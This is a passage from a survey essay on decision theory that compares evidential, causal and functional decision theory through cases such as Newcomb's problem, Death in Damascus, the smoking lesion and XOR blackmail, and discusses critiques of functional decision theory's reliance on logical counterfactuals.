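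One of Ahmed and Price's two objections to the example is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. A defender of EDT can say that Mary never chooses between whole rows of the table, because she always knows which announcement she has heard. Among bets that follow the same announcement, those on the Red Sox do better. The woman with the termite letter could defend paying in the same way.

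Their other objection is that the story is subtly incoherent, and it relies on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. It is hard to imagine what Mary is supposed to think. A perfect predictor has just told her that she will win, and she is free to bet on either team, so whichever team she picks will win. Yet she also believes that her bets make no difference to the games, and that the Yankees win nine times in ten. Isaacs and Levinstein mention similar reservations. They find it odd that there are forecasts of whether a bet will win, and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies.

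A follower of CDT doesn't do as well here as it first appears, because she can't count on making 70 cents a game if she can predict her own bets well. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that she has no opinion about which bet she will make. But suppose she is sure she will bet on the Yankees, and then hears that she will lose. She should conclude that the Red Sox will win, and CDT then tells her to bet on them. If she treats her bet as independent of the game, CDT recommends the Yankees after both announcements only if her initial credence that she will bet on them is between about 18% and 82%.

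Torture is a better example of a case where wealth counts against EDT, because paying leaves John poorer and no safer. Isaacs and Levinstein use the steps of Ahmed and Price's own argument to conclude that EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option.

### Wells's coin toss

Wells also tried to find a case in which followers of the two theories have the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, and she can either have it for free or pay $3,000 for it, so paying is plainly silly.

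Wells then adds a predictor, who controls a light and forecasts whether the agent will pay. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns it off if the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin. She can look at the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

If the predictor is never wrong, these are the expected values of her options under EDT once she has looked:

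| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If a follower of EDT looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A coin decided what was in the box, so the CDT follower's better result can't be due to better opportunities.

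According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed replied in 2020 that Wells's two agents face different decision problems because they have different beliefs about what they will do. The follower of EDT expects to pay for the box if she looks, and the follower of CDT expects not to. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the reply. It is somewhat persuasive about the first decision, since anyone who expected to pay $3,000 after looking would be sensible not to look. But the agents' expectations differ only because they follow different theories, so it seems strange to excuse EDT on that ground.

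### A coin that could save a life

Followers of CDT also lose in some cases, and Lewis's reply doesn't always help them. Yudkowsky and Soares return to the traveller who meets Death in Damascus, but in their version Death never makes a mistake. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under EDT she still stays in Damascus, which at least saves her the $1,000.

Under CDT she needs a credence p that Death will be in Damascus tomorrow, which she holds fixed as she considers each act:

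$$U(\text{stay}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) \qquad U(\text{flee}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p - 1{,}000$$

Staying looks better if p is below 50.05%, and fleeing looks better if it is above. But the more she expects to stay, the more she should expect Death to be in Damascus. James Joyce proposed that she keep adjusting her beliefs until she is indifferent. She is then 50.05% confident that she will stay, and each act has a causal expected utility of $499,500. Where she goes is then decided by some process in her head that Death can predict but she can't. She dies either way, and about half the time she has also wasted $1,000 on the journey.

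Now someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. If she flips it to choose the city, Death can't foresee where she will be, and she has a 50% chance of surviving. Under CDT, using the coin is worth $499,500 for every p, because it gives her an even mixture of staying and fleeing, or $499,499 after she pays for it. But for every p, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $499,500 or more. So under CDT she should refuse the coin, even though she is certain that she will die without it, whereas under EDT she should buy it.

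Even if Death is right only 99% of the time, refusing the coin leaves her just a 1% chance of survival, and CDT still recommends refusing because its calculation uses only p.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational, and I think they are right. A two-boxer can say that there was no million in the room for her to take, but the traveller has no similar defence, because by her own reasoning one of the two cities was safe and she could have gone there. Nor can she excuse herself by saying that she had about an even chance and was unlucky, because she knew beforehand that she would be unlucky.

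Her refusal also fits badly with one of the main reasons for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the reason as a general principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify. One-boxing violates the principle, because taking both boxes would always bring $1,000 more. In Damascus, once the traveller has settled on a city, she knows she would survive in the other. The principle therefore seems to rule out both cities, but it doesn't rule out the coin, since she can't know how the toss will turn out.

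### A box that costs more than it is worth

In Damascus, every option is bad without the coin, so perhaps we shouldn't expect much of any theory there. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a case in which the agent could walk away. A seller offers her two boxes for $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. His predictions are right 75% of the time.

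The seller expects her to buy at most one box, so at least one box contains $3. Her credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. That box has a causal expected value of at least $1.50, which is more than the $1 price, so under CDT she buys a box. But whichever one she buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left that box empty. The box she buys is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, which is less than she paid. Under EDT she uses the 25% chance that a box she buys is full, so she keeps her dollar.

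Deliberating longer doesn't help her. If she starts to lean towards one box, she becomes more confident that it is empty, and the other looks more attractive. At least one box always looks worth $1 or more.

A defender of CDT might rightly point out that the agent usually had a profitable choice, because when the seller correctly predicts her purchase, the box she leaves behind contains $3. But this doesn't help her find the money. Nor can the defender say that the seller kept a better opportunity for other people, since someone who buys nothing neither gains nor loses money, and the agent could have done the same. This makes the case more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem, and it needs only a moderately good predictor.

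### Fair problems

Both sides can complain that the cases they lose are rigged, and some cases can be. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a theory that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is usually terrible advice, but people who follow the theory do very well if a predictor rewards them for following it and punishes everyone else. A predictor could reward or punish people for following any theory, so no theory does best in every possible problem.

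They therefore want to judge theories only on fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in that problem, and not on which theory she uses to decide. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays only followers of EDT, or pays people for what they would do in some other problem, for instance by giving $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

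By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair. The predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box, and anyone who predictably does so can get the million, whatever theory she follows. Gibbard and Harper concluded instead that one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this can explain why a bad theory does well in an isolated case, but only if we already have other grounds for thinking the theory is bad. Alphabetical choice fails nearly everywhere else, which gives us such grounds, and they think the smoking lesion does the same for EDT. But when the theory is new and the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational, the explanation begs the question. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that getting rich in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because its followers' success does not generalise.

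A two-boxer can still reject the standard. Wells thinks results are informative only if everyone has an equal opportunity to do well, and he thinks Newcomb's problem fails this condition because the predictor has already favoured some people over others. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem fair as long as the predictor responds only to what people will do. But this assumes that predicting an act is relevantly like responding to the act itself, which a causal decision theorist denies. So an appeal to fairness doesn't end the standoff that Lewis described.

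Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition also has a problem. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, and someone punishes anyone who acts as an exact copy of Fiona would. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the game appears fair, but Fiona always loses and a follower of CDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares feel that this is unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result in this game with the result Carl, who follows CDT, gets in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. But they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, or whether this is always possible.

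Their claim for FDT is suitably hedged. They say it appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. Their search for such a problem would be more impressive if they had defined fairness beforehand. Without a definition, it is too easy to decide that a problem is unfair because one's favourite theory loses in it.

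### Making everyone follow the same theory

Sjölander (June 2026) complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining what that means. He suggests taking the point of view of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, perhaps through education. Let U(d) be the utility a person would get if the policy-maker made everyone follow theory d. He measures a theory's performance by the population average of this utility, E(U(d)).

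He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure, assuming that people have accurate beliefs about whatever averages their theory tells them to use, and that the theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

The proof relies on the fact that EDT and CDT, as he defines them, use averages for the whole population. If everyone has the right averages, everyone who follows the same theory chooses the same act. The result of a theory is then the average utility when the whole population performs that act. CDT picks the act for which this average is highest, so no theory that gives everybody the same advice can do better.

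In the smoking lesion case, the average payoff is $501,000 if the policy-maker imposes CDT and everyone smokes, and $500,000 if she imposes EDT and everyone refrains. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about the lesion problem can also be made against this comparison, because once everyone follows EDT, nobody could observe the correlation that makes them refrain.

Sjölander favours a third theory, personal decision theory, under which each person should choose what would be best for her rather than for the average member of the population. Suppose 60% of people would be happy if they smoked and miserable if they didn't, and the other 40% would be the reverse. Under CDT as he defines it, everyone should smoke, and 60% end up happy. If everyone followed personal decision theory, they would all be happy. He proves that no theory does better than this one under the same two assumptions. But for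 personal decision theory, having accurate beliefs means that each person knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, so it is unsurprising that she chooses well. Many philosophers would also say that under CDT an agent should already use her credences about her own case, and Sjölander suspects that some of them have understood it that way.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. If the predictor can detect which theory people follow, or something that the theory affects, such as their eye movements as they think, then the theory influences what is in the box as well as what they choose. Write x for the small prize and z for the large one. Let q<sub>CDT</sub> be the chance that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes if everyone follows CDT, and q<sub>EDT</sub> the same chance if everyone follows EDT. Then

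$$E(U(\text{CDT})) = x + z\,(1-q_{\text{CDT}}) \qquad E(U(\text{EDT})) = z\,(1-q_{\text{EDT}})$$

CDT does better only if q<sub>CDT</sub> − q<sub>EDT</sub> is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000. If switching everyone from EDT to CDT made the predictor just one percentage point more likely to expect two-boxing, each person would gain $1,000 from the transparent box but lose $10,000 on average from the opaque one.

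EDT uses the same threshold for a different quantity. It recommends one-boxing if two-boxers are more likely than one-boxers, by over 0.001, to have been predicted to take both boxes. That difference is a correlation, while Sjölander's is the effect of changing the theory people follow. The two can differ greatly. If a predictor relies entirely on people's age, sex and education, he may still do well enough that EDT recommends one-boxing. But teaching everyone EDT wouldn't change his forecasts, because it wouldn't change anyone's age, sex or education. Everyone would then give up $1,000 and get nothing in return. If the predictor instead responds fully to the theory people follow, Sjölander's difference is 1 and EDT wins by $999,000. Newcomb's problem specifies only that the predictor is reliable, which isn't enough to settle which theory does better on Sjölander's measure.

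A theory that tells people to randomise can beat both a theory that tells them always to one-box and a theory that tells them always to two-box. This happens if a small chance of two-boxing earns them some of the extra $1,000 on average while hardly affecting the forecast.

Sjölander presents the measure as objective, and it does apply equally to every theory, but it is a causal measure because it depends on what would happen if someone intervened to change the theory people follow. A defender of EDT could instead propose the average utility of people who in fact follow each theory, which would sometimes give a different ranking. In Neal's story, the lesion causes cancer and also makes people use a rule such as CDT. EDT's followers in that population are healthier on average than CDT's, yet teaching everyone EDT wouldn't prevent any cancer. For a policy-maker, the causal measure is clearly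 the right one. A two-boxer standing in front of the boxes can accept it as a guide to what schools should teach and still say that the contents of her own box are settled and that she should take both.

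## Functional decision theory

Someone who faced Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem many times would do best, on average, by taking one box and smoking. Neither EDT nor CDT, in its plain form, recommends both. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because they thought the two problems had the same structure, in which something the agent can't now affect determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to accept a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to recommend both with a single rule. To justify this rule, they need a difference between a predictor and a lesion that should matter to someone deciding what to do.

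### The precommitment test

In his 1969 paper, Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, had challenged one-boxers to name such a difference. Yudkowsky (2010) answered in *Timeless Decision Theory* by asking what a follower of CDT would do if she could bind herself in advance. His example used chewing gum, to avoid a clash with what readers know about cigarettes. A gene inclines people to chew gum and also gives most of them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%.

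Suppose the woman can make a resolution she is certain to keep. Before the predictor examines her, she would resolve to take only one box, because the resolution would cause him to expect her to do so and fill the box. But she has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, however early she does it. The resolution wouldn't remove the gene, and it would raise her risk of dying by 10 percentage points if she has the gene and by 3 if she doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test to smoking. Under CDT she would turn down an offer to bind her not to smoke, since it would cost her $1,000 and wouldn't change her chance of cancer.

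A two-boxer can agree that an early resolution to one-box would have caused the box to be full, and object only that it is too late to make one once the predictor has left. So the test doesn't show that one-boxing is rational, and Yudkowsky offered it only as a preliminary argument. But it does weaken a popular argument for two-boxing, that one-boxing must be irrational because refraining from smoking is. Even by a causal theorist's standards, how a person is disposed to decide influences what is in the box but not whether they have the lesion.

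### Two calculators and two prisoners

FDT starts from a connection between systems that carry out the same calculation. Suppose someone in Paris types 6288 + 1048 into a calculator, and someone in Tokyo types the same sum into a different model. Both display 7336, though neither calculator affects the other. They needn't have a common history either, since a working calculator built by aliens would also show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The behaviour of two systems subjunctively depends on a function if both compute it, whether or not one causes the other. The match can be imperfect, because calculators sometimes malfunction and predictors are sometimes wrong.

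In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a clerk in Paris copies down the number on a calculator's display, her note depends on the result of the sum, just as the display does. Mere correlation doesn't count as dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

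They apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The woman and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The woman's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. Under CDT the woman defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, and they get $1,000 each.

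In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who follows FDT treats her choice and her twin's as results of the same reasoning. If that reasoning leads to cooperation, they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it leads to defection, they both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, but because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that weaker versions of this case are common. In one of their examples, voting costs each of ten people $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT and know it, each can expect the others to reason as she does, so they all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten followers of CDT would stay home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote. This overstates the contrast, because under CDT it is worth voting as soon as the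 chance that all nine others will vote exceeds 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. Followers of CDT can therefore coordinate, though CDT doesn't guarantee that they will.

Another example is a woman who hates exercise but would gain a great deal from going to the gym a few dozen times. Under CDT she skips it this week, because going once won't make her go next week. Under FDT she treats this week's decision and next week's as the same calculation, and goes. This works only if the two decisions are that similar. They may not be, because next week she will know whether she went this week, and she may be more tired or have a better excuse.

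### The output in place of the act

According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), FDT advises an agent to choose the output of her algorithm that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything else that runs the same algorithm.

Write F for the woman's decision function, which takes what she has observed, x, and returns an act. (It also takes her beliefs and her diagram of how things depend on one another as inputs, which the notation here leaves out.) With V for the value of the outcome, the theories recommend

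$$\text{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ x\big)$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(F(x)=a)\big)$$

Here "arg max" means the act a with the highest expected value. Both formulas use Pearl's interventions, but at different points on the diagram. Under CDT the woman intervenes on her physical act. In Newcomb's problem this cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act, so the forecast stays the same. Under FDT she intervenes on the output of F. Arrows run from that output to her act and, because the predictor has in effect computed F himself, to the forecast. Both change when she supposes a different output.

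A CDT agent also updates her beliefs on her observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output she is deciding. As a result, the FDT agent sometimes acts against what she can plainly see, as does an agent following updateless decision theory.

All three theories agree when the act causes everything that correlates with it. They can recommend different acts when something, such as a predictor, responds to how the agent decides.

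### What changes and what stays fixed

In Newcomb's problem, the woman's act, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box all vary with the output of her decision function, while the predictor's 99% accuracy and the $1,000 in the transparent box stay fixed. Her expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so she takes one. But under FDT these payoffs don't depend on what she already believes she will do.

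Once she has worked this out, she can be 99% sure that the box is full, but under FDT she should still take only that box. Considering two boxes at this point still means supposing that F had a different output, and then the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. Under Jeffrey's ratifiability test, she would change her mind and take both, because the test holds the forecast fixed while she considers going back on her decision. FDT only requires her to think that the forecast and the choice depend on the same function, not that her choice sends a signal into the past.

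In the lesion case her act changes with the output, but the lesion and her chance of cancer don't, because neither results from anyone's working out what she will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares find that smoking wins by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion. The margin was a full $1,000 under CDT. It is smaller here because of the way they formalise the problem, in which the lesion gives her a taste for smoking and she can't tell whether she has it. If she doesn't have the lesion, she has other preferences and so computes a different function, which makes her refrain. The function she is deciding for controls her act only if she has the lesion. With p = 0.5,

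$$\mathbb{E}(V\mid do(F=\text{smoke})) = 0.5 \times (10{,}000 + 1{,}000) + 0.5 \times 990{,}000 = 500{,}500$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V\mid do(F=\text{refrain})) = 0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 990{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

XOR blackmail is more surprising. When the woman gets the letter about termites, she is deciding the value of F(letter). This affects whether she would pay and whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether the house has termites. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance of termites, then people in her position who would pay lose $100,900 on average and those who would refuse lose $100,000, so she refuses. She still uses the original 10%, even though someone who would refuse gets the letter only if her house has termites.

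She would also refuse under CDT, but for a different reason. Suppose she refuses, finds termites, and someone asks what would have happened if she had paid. Under CDT, she would answer that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have been $1,000 poorer. That answer implies that a predictor who never errs would have made a mistake. Under FDT, she would answer that the predictor wouldn't have sent the letter.

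Death in Damascus is easy for a functional decision theorist if Death never errs. Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey. If someone offers her the truly random coin for $1, she buys it, because nothing else gives her a chance of surviving.

The next table sets out which facts an agent lets vary as she compares her options:

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
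|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the opaque box | Vary | Fixed | Vary |
| Her twin's choice | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Whether she has the lesion | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Whether the house has termites | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Whether the predictor sends the letter | Fixed | Fixed | Varies |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT preserves too many correlations between an act and the rest of the world, and CDT too few. But FDT avoids both errors only because they draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the forecast in Newcomb's problem, and none from it to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The right diagram is much less obvious if, for example, the predictor relies on statistics about people like the agent.

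### If a calculation had come out differently

To use the formula, the woman must suppose in turn that F(x) has each of several outputs. But F is a mathematical function, so it always returns the same act for the same input. All but one of her suppositions are therefore impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. FDT needs a kind called logical counterfactuals, which are about what would happen if a fixed computation had a different output.

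Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it is true. It could give, for instance, the probability of one famous conjecture if another were false. They don't know how to define this operation, so they assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on the output of F. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows in causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Nobody has worked out how to infer logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

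Proponents of functional decision theory think the difficulty of reasoning about logically impossible suppositions is a technical problem, not a flaw in the idea. Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and adjusting for it. These examples are somewhat reassuring, but mathematicians can explore both possibilities because they don't know which is true, whereas an agent that knows its own workings might be able to prove what it will do while it is still deciding.

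### A spurious proof

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers one method based on diagrams and another based on searching for proofs. The second seems promising for a computer program because it needs no diagram. The program has its own source code and a description of its surroundings, and it tries to prove what it would get from each act. This can go wrong even in a very simple choice.

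Suppose a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof, up to some generous limit on length, of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. It should take the $10, since that note is worth more.

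Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". In the program's logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. By its own rule, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because it gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof within the limit, S is true. The program can prove this much from its source code.
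4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. A version of the theorem covers proofs of limited length, provided that the limit is high enough.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of S, and takes the $5.

The proof is spurious, though it contains no error. S is true, but its second half is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, and the program doesn't take the $10 because it has proved S. A person would say that the program would have got $10 if it had taken the $10, using "if" in a stronger sense than it has in the program's logic.

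One repair is to have the program first search for a proof that it won't perform some act, and perform that act immediately if it finds one. If its reasoning is sound and it searches far enough, it will never find such a proof, so it can't dismiss the $10 by proving that it won't take it. This repair blocks certain proofs but doesn't explain what the supposition means. FDT avoids the problem because its diagram specifies that taking the $10 brings $10. But someone has to supply the right diagram, which is difficult when the problem involves predictors.

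### Whether the theory is underspecified

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended another round of major revisions, but the journal rejected it. He published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One was that the theory lacks its central part. Under FDT, an agent supposes that FDT recommends each act in turn and compares the outcomes, but the theory includes no account of how to work out the outcomes' probabilities when the supposition is impossible.

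He argues that the obvious models don't help. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, but by their standards anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the woman reasoned this way about two-boxing, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, but she could equally conclude that it would contain a million dollars or a round square.

The agent presumably wants to keep her confidence in ordinary arithmetic while supposing that F has a different output. But arithmetic implies that F doesn't, so her probabilities would break the usual rules, under which a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. This matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they say that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from more basic principles, also covers FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay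 coherent when she supposes something.

Schwarz also asks whether F's recommendations in other problems would have changed if it had recommended something different in this one. If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of choosing another act in a different problem. The same question arises with a calculator. If 6288 + 1048 had come to 3159, it isn't clear whether 6288 + 1049 would have come to 3160 or stayed at 7337.

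In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's use of words such as "not" and "and" from the theorist's. When the agent supposes something contradictory, we can treat her as giving some of her words a different meaning. She may then be certain of a sentence that looks like a contradiction, while our description of her credences obeys the ordinary rules. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't tell her which of the many reinterpretations to use. Kocurek agrees that the account is incomplete. Schwarz is therefore right about FDT as it stands, but his objection doesn't show that the theory can't be completed.

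### Supposing something possible

Schwarz questions whether FDT needs an impossible supposition. The woman could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible. Kocurek develops a similar idea. "The agent's decision algorithm" can refer to the function she actually uses or to whichever function she would use in the imagined situation, much as "the prime minister" can mean the current one or whoever might hold the office. On the second reading, "if her algorithm recommended one box" describes something that could have happened. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people better anyway, because they don't know what algorithm they use. He says FDT still recommends taking one box, smoking, and staying in Damascus.

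Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used another function. They argue that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function making different forecasts, which brings back the original difficulty. This objection seems weak in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined her and would have seen a different sort of person if she had been one at the time.

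The problem is more serious in the twin case. If the calculator in Paris had carried out a different sum, the one in Tokyo would still have shown 7336. Similarly, if the woman had used a different algorithm, a twin who grew up somewhere else would presumably still have used the old one. Supposing that she used a different algorithm, which is possible, therefore gives her no reason to cooperate unless something in their shared history would have changed them both. For similarity of reasoning alone to give her a reason, she seems to need the impossible supposition that the same algorithm produced a different output.

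Kocurek grants that an artificial agent with access to its source code may also need to reason about impossibilities. Such an agent can be certain which function it computes, and remain certain while supposing that the function has a different output. FDT was developed with agents of this kind in mind from the beginning, so a reading that avoids impossible suppositions doesn't cover the case FDT was mainly meant for.

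### Whether CDT imagines the impossible too

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, the woman can perform only one of the acts she is considering. When she follows CDT, she imagines her act changing while her decision function and the forecast stay the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They argue that if it makes no sense to say that she controls the output of her function, it makes no sense to say that a deterministic agent controls her act either.

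Schwarz denies that CDT involves imagining that an agent's body disobeys her decision function. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function recommends one box. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only Pearl's version of CDT and ignore most of the others.

Determinism does cause trouble for CDT, as Schwarz explains in discussing Gallow's 2023 theory of counterfactuals. Suppose the woman lives in a deterministic world. It seems that if she had chosen differently, the laws of nature would still have held and the universe would have begun in the same way. Yet the laws and the initial state together imply her actual choice. Giving up either assumption is awkward for CDT. Gallow claims that we can keep both, but Schwarz isn't convinced.

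But the two theories face somewhat different problems. FDT requires reasoning about a world in which F(x) has a different value, which is contradictory, and there is no agreed account of how to do this. Philosophers do have several detailed accounts of how to reason about a world with a slightly different past, which involves no contradiction.

The exchange does help FDT in one respect. Schwarz can say that the woman's function would have recommended one box, but only if "her function" means whichever function she would then have been using. If a causal theorist may read the phrase that way, so may a follower of FDT. Both then accept that the supposition is possible but disagree about what else would have been different. Schwarz holds the contents of the box fixed because they were in place before she chose. A follower of FDT lets them vary because the predictor would have examined someone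 with a different function. For an agent that knows its own program exactly, the supposition remains impossible under either theory.

### Conditioning without logical counterfactuals

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) proposes to do without logical counterfactuals. It describes an idealised agent that predicts its own acts as well as what it will observe. The agent considers many possible universes, each a program that generates both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know what policy it is following. To evaluate an act, it conditions on performing that act, which shifts its credence towards universes in which it does so.

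This can lead it to cooperate with a twin. Suppose it gives credence s to universes in which the other player runs the same program. In the remaining universes, the other player's choice matches its own half the time, and the agent is equally likely to cooperate in either kind of universe. The probability that the choices match is then s + (1 − s)/2. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better if this probability exceeds 50.05%, which requires s to be more than 0.1%.

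The agent has reason to give such universes some credence because it starts out treating simpler universes as more probable, and a program that uses one routine for two players is shorter than one with a separate routine for each. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that starts with this preference for simplicity always treats its own policy as evidence about its surroundings. They say this captures some of the core ideas of FDT using only ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent never has to suppose that a known function had a different output, because it isn't certain which function it is.

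The proposal gets the twin case right, but the paper acknowledges that it is a form of EDT, so it probably keeps EDT's weaknesses. When the termite letter arrives, conditioning on paying would raise the agent's credence that the house is sound, so the agent would probably pay. The paper also shows that the agent can get stuck with a bad policy. If it believes that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it never departs and so never finds out that the belief is wrong. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. The woman in the cosmic ray problem was in a similar position when she took $1 because she was nearly sure that she always would.

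The idealised agent is also impractical, because no computer could run it. Its guarantee of consistent mutual prediction requires all the agents to consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. Practical approximations might still cooperate with copies of themselves. But conditioning treats a twin's choice and the state of the house the same way, as facts that an act gives evidence about, and FDT was supposed to improve on EDT by distinguishing them.

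## Telling a predictor from a lesion

FDT lets a forecast vary with the agent's decision but holds a lesion fixed, because only the predictor models her reasoning. This classifies the standard examples the way Yudkowsky and Soares want. But some ways of forecasting a choice involve hardly any reasoning about the person choosing.

Four versions of Newcomb's problem differ only in how the money gets into the opaque box. In each, the box is full for 80% of the people who take one box and 20% of those who take both, and the woman knows nothing about herself that would change these figures in her case.

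- A simulator copies the state of her brain and runs the copy forward to see what it chooses.
- A psychologist interviews her and works out from the way she reasons what she will conclude.
- A statistician looks up her birthplace and age, and checks how people like her usually choose.
- Nobody predicts anything. A gene inclines its carriers to take one box and also gives them a faint smell, and a sensor at the door releases $1,000,000 into the box when it detects the smell.

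EDT values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000 in every version. The other theories treat them as follows:

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | One box | Both, if she is sure she isn't the simulation | One box |
| Psychologist | One box | Both | One box |
| Statistician | One box | Both | Disputed |
| Gene and sensor | One box | Both | Both |

FDT still recommends taking one box against the psychologist, even though he sometimes gets people wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model only weakens the dependence. The statistician is harder to classify because he has no model of her reasoning.

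In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that the statistician is in the same category as the gene. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A predictor who knows only the woman's nationality can predict her choice better than chance without doing anything like running her algorithm. So can a predictor who paints the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing she will find it hard to leave behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was meant to be a main reason for adopting it.

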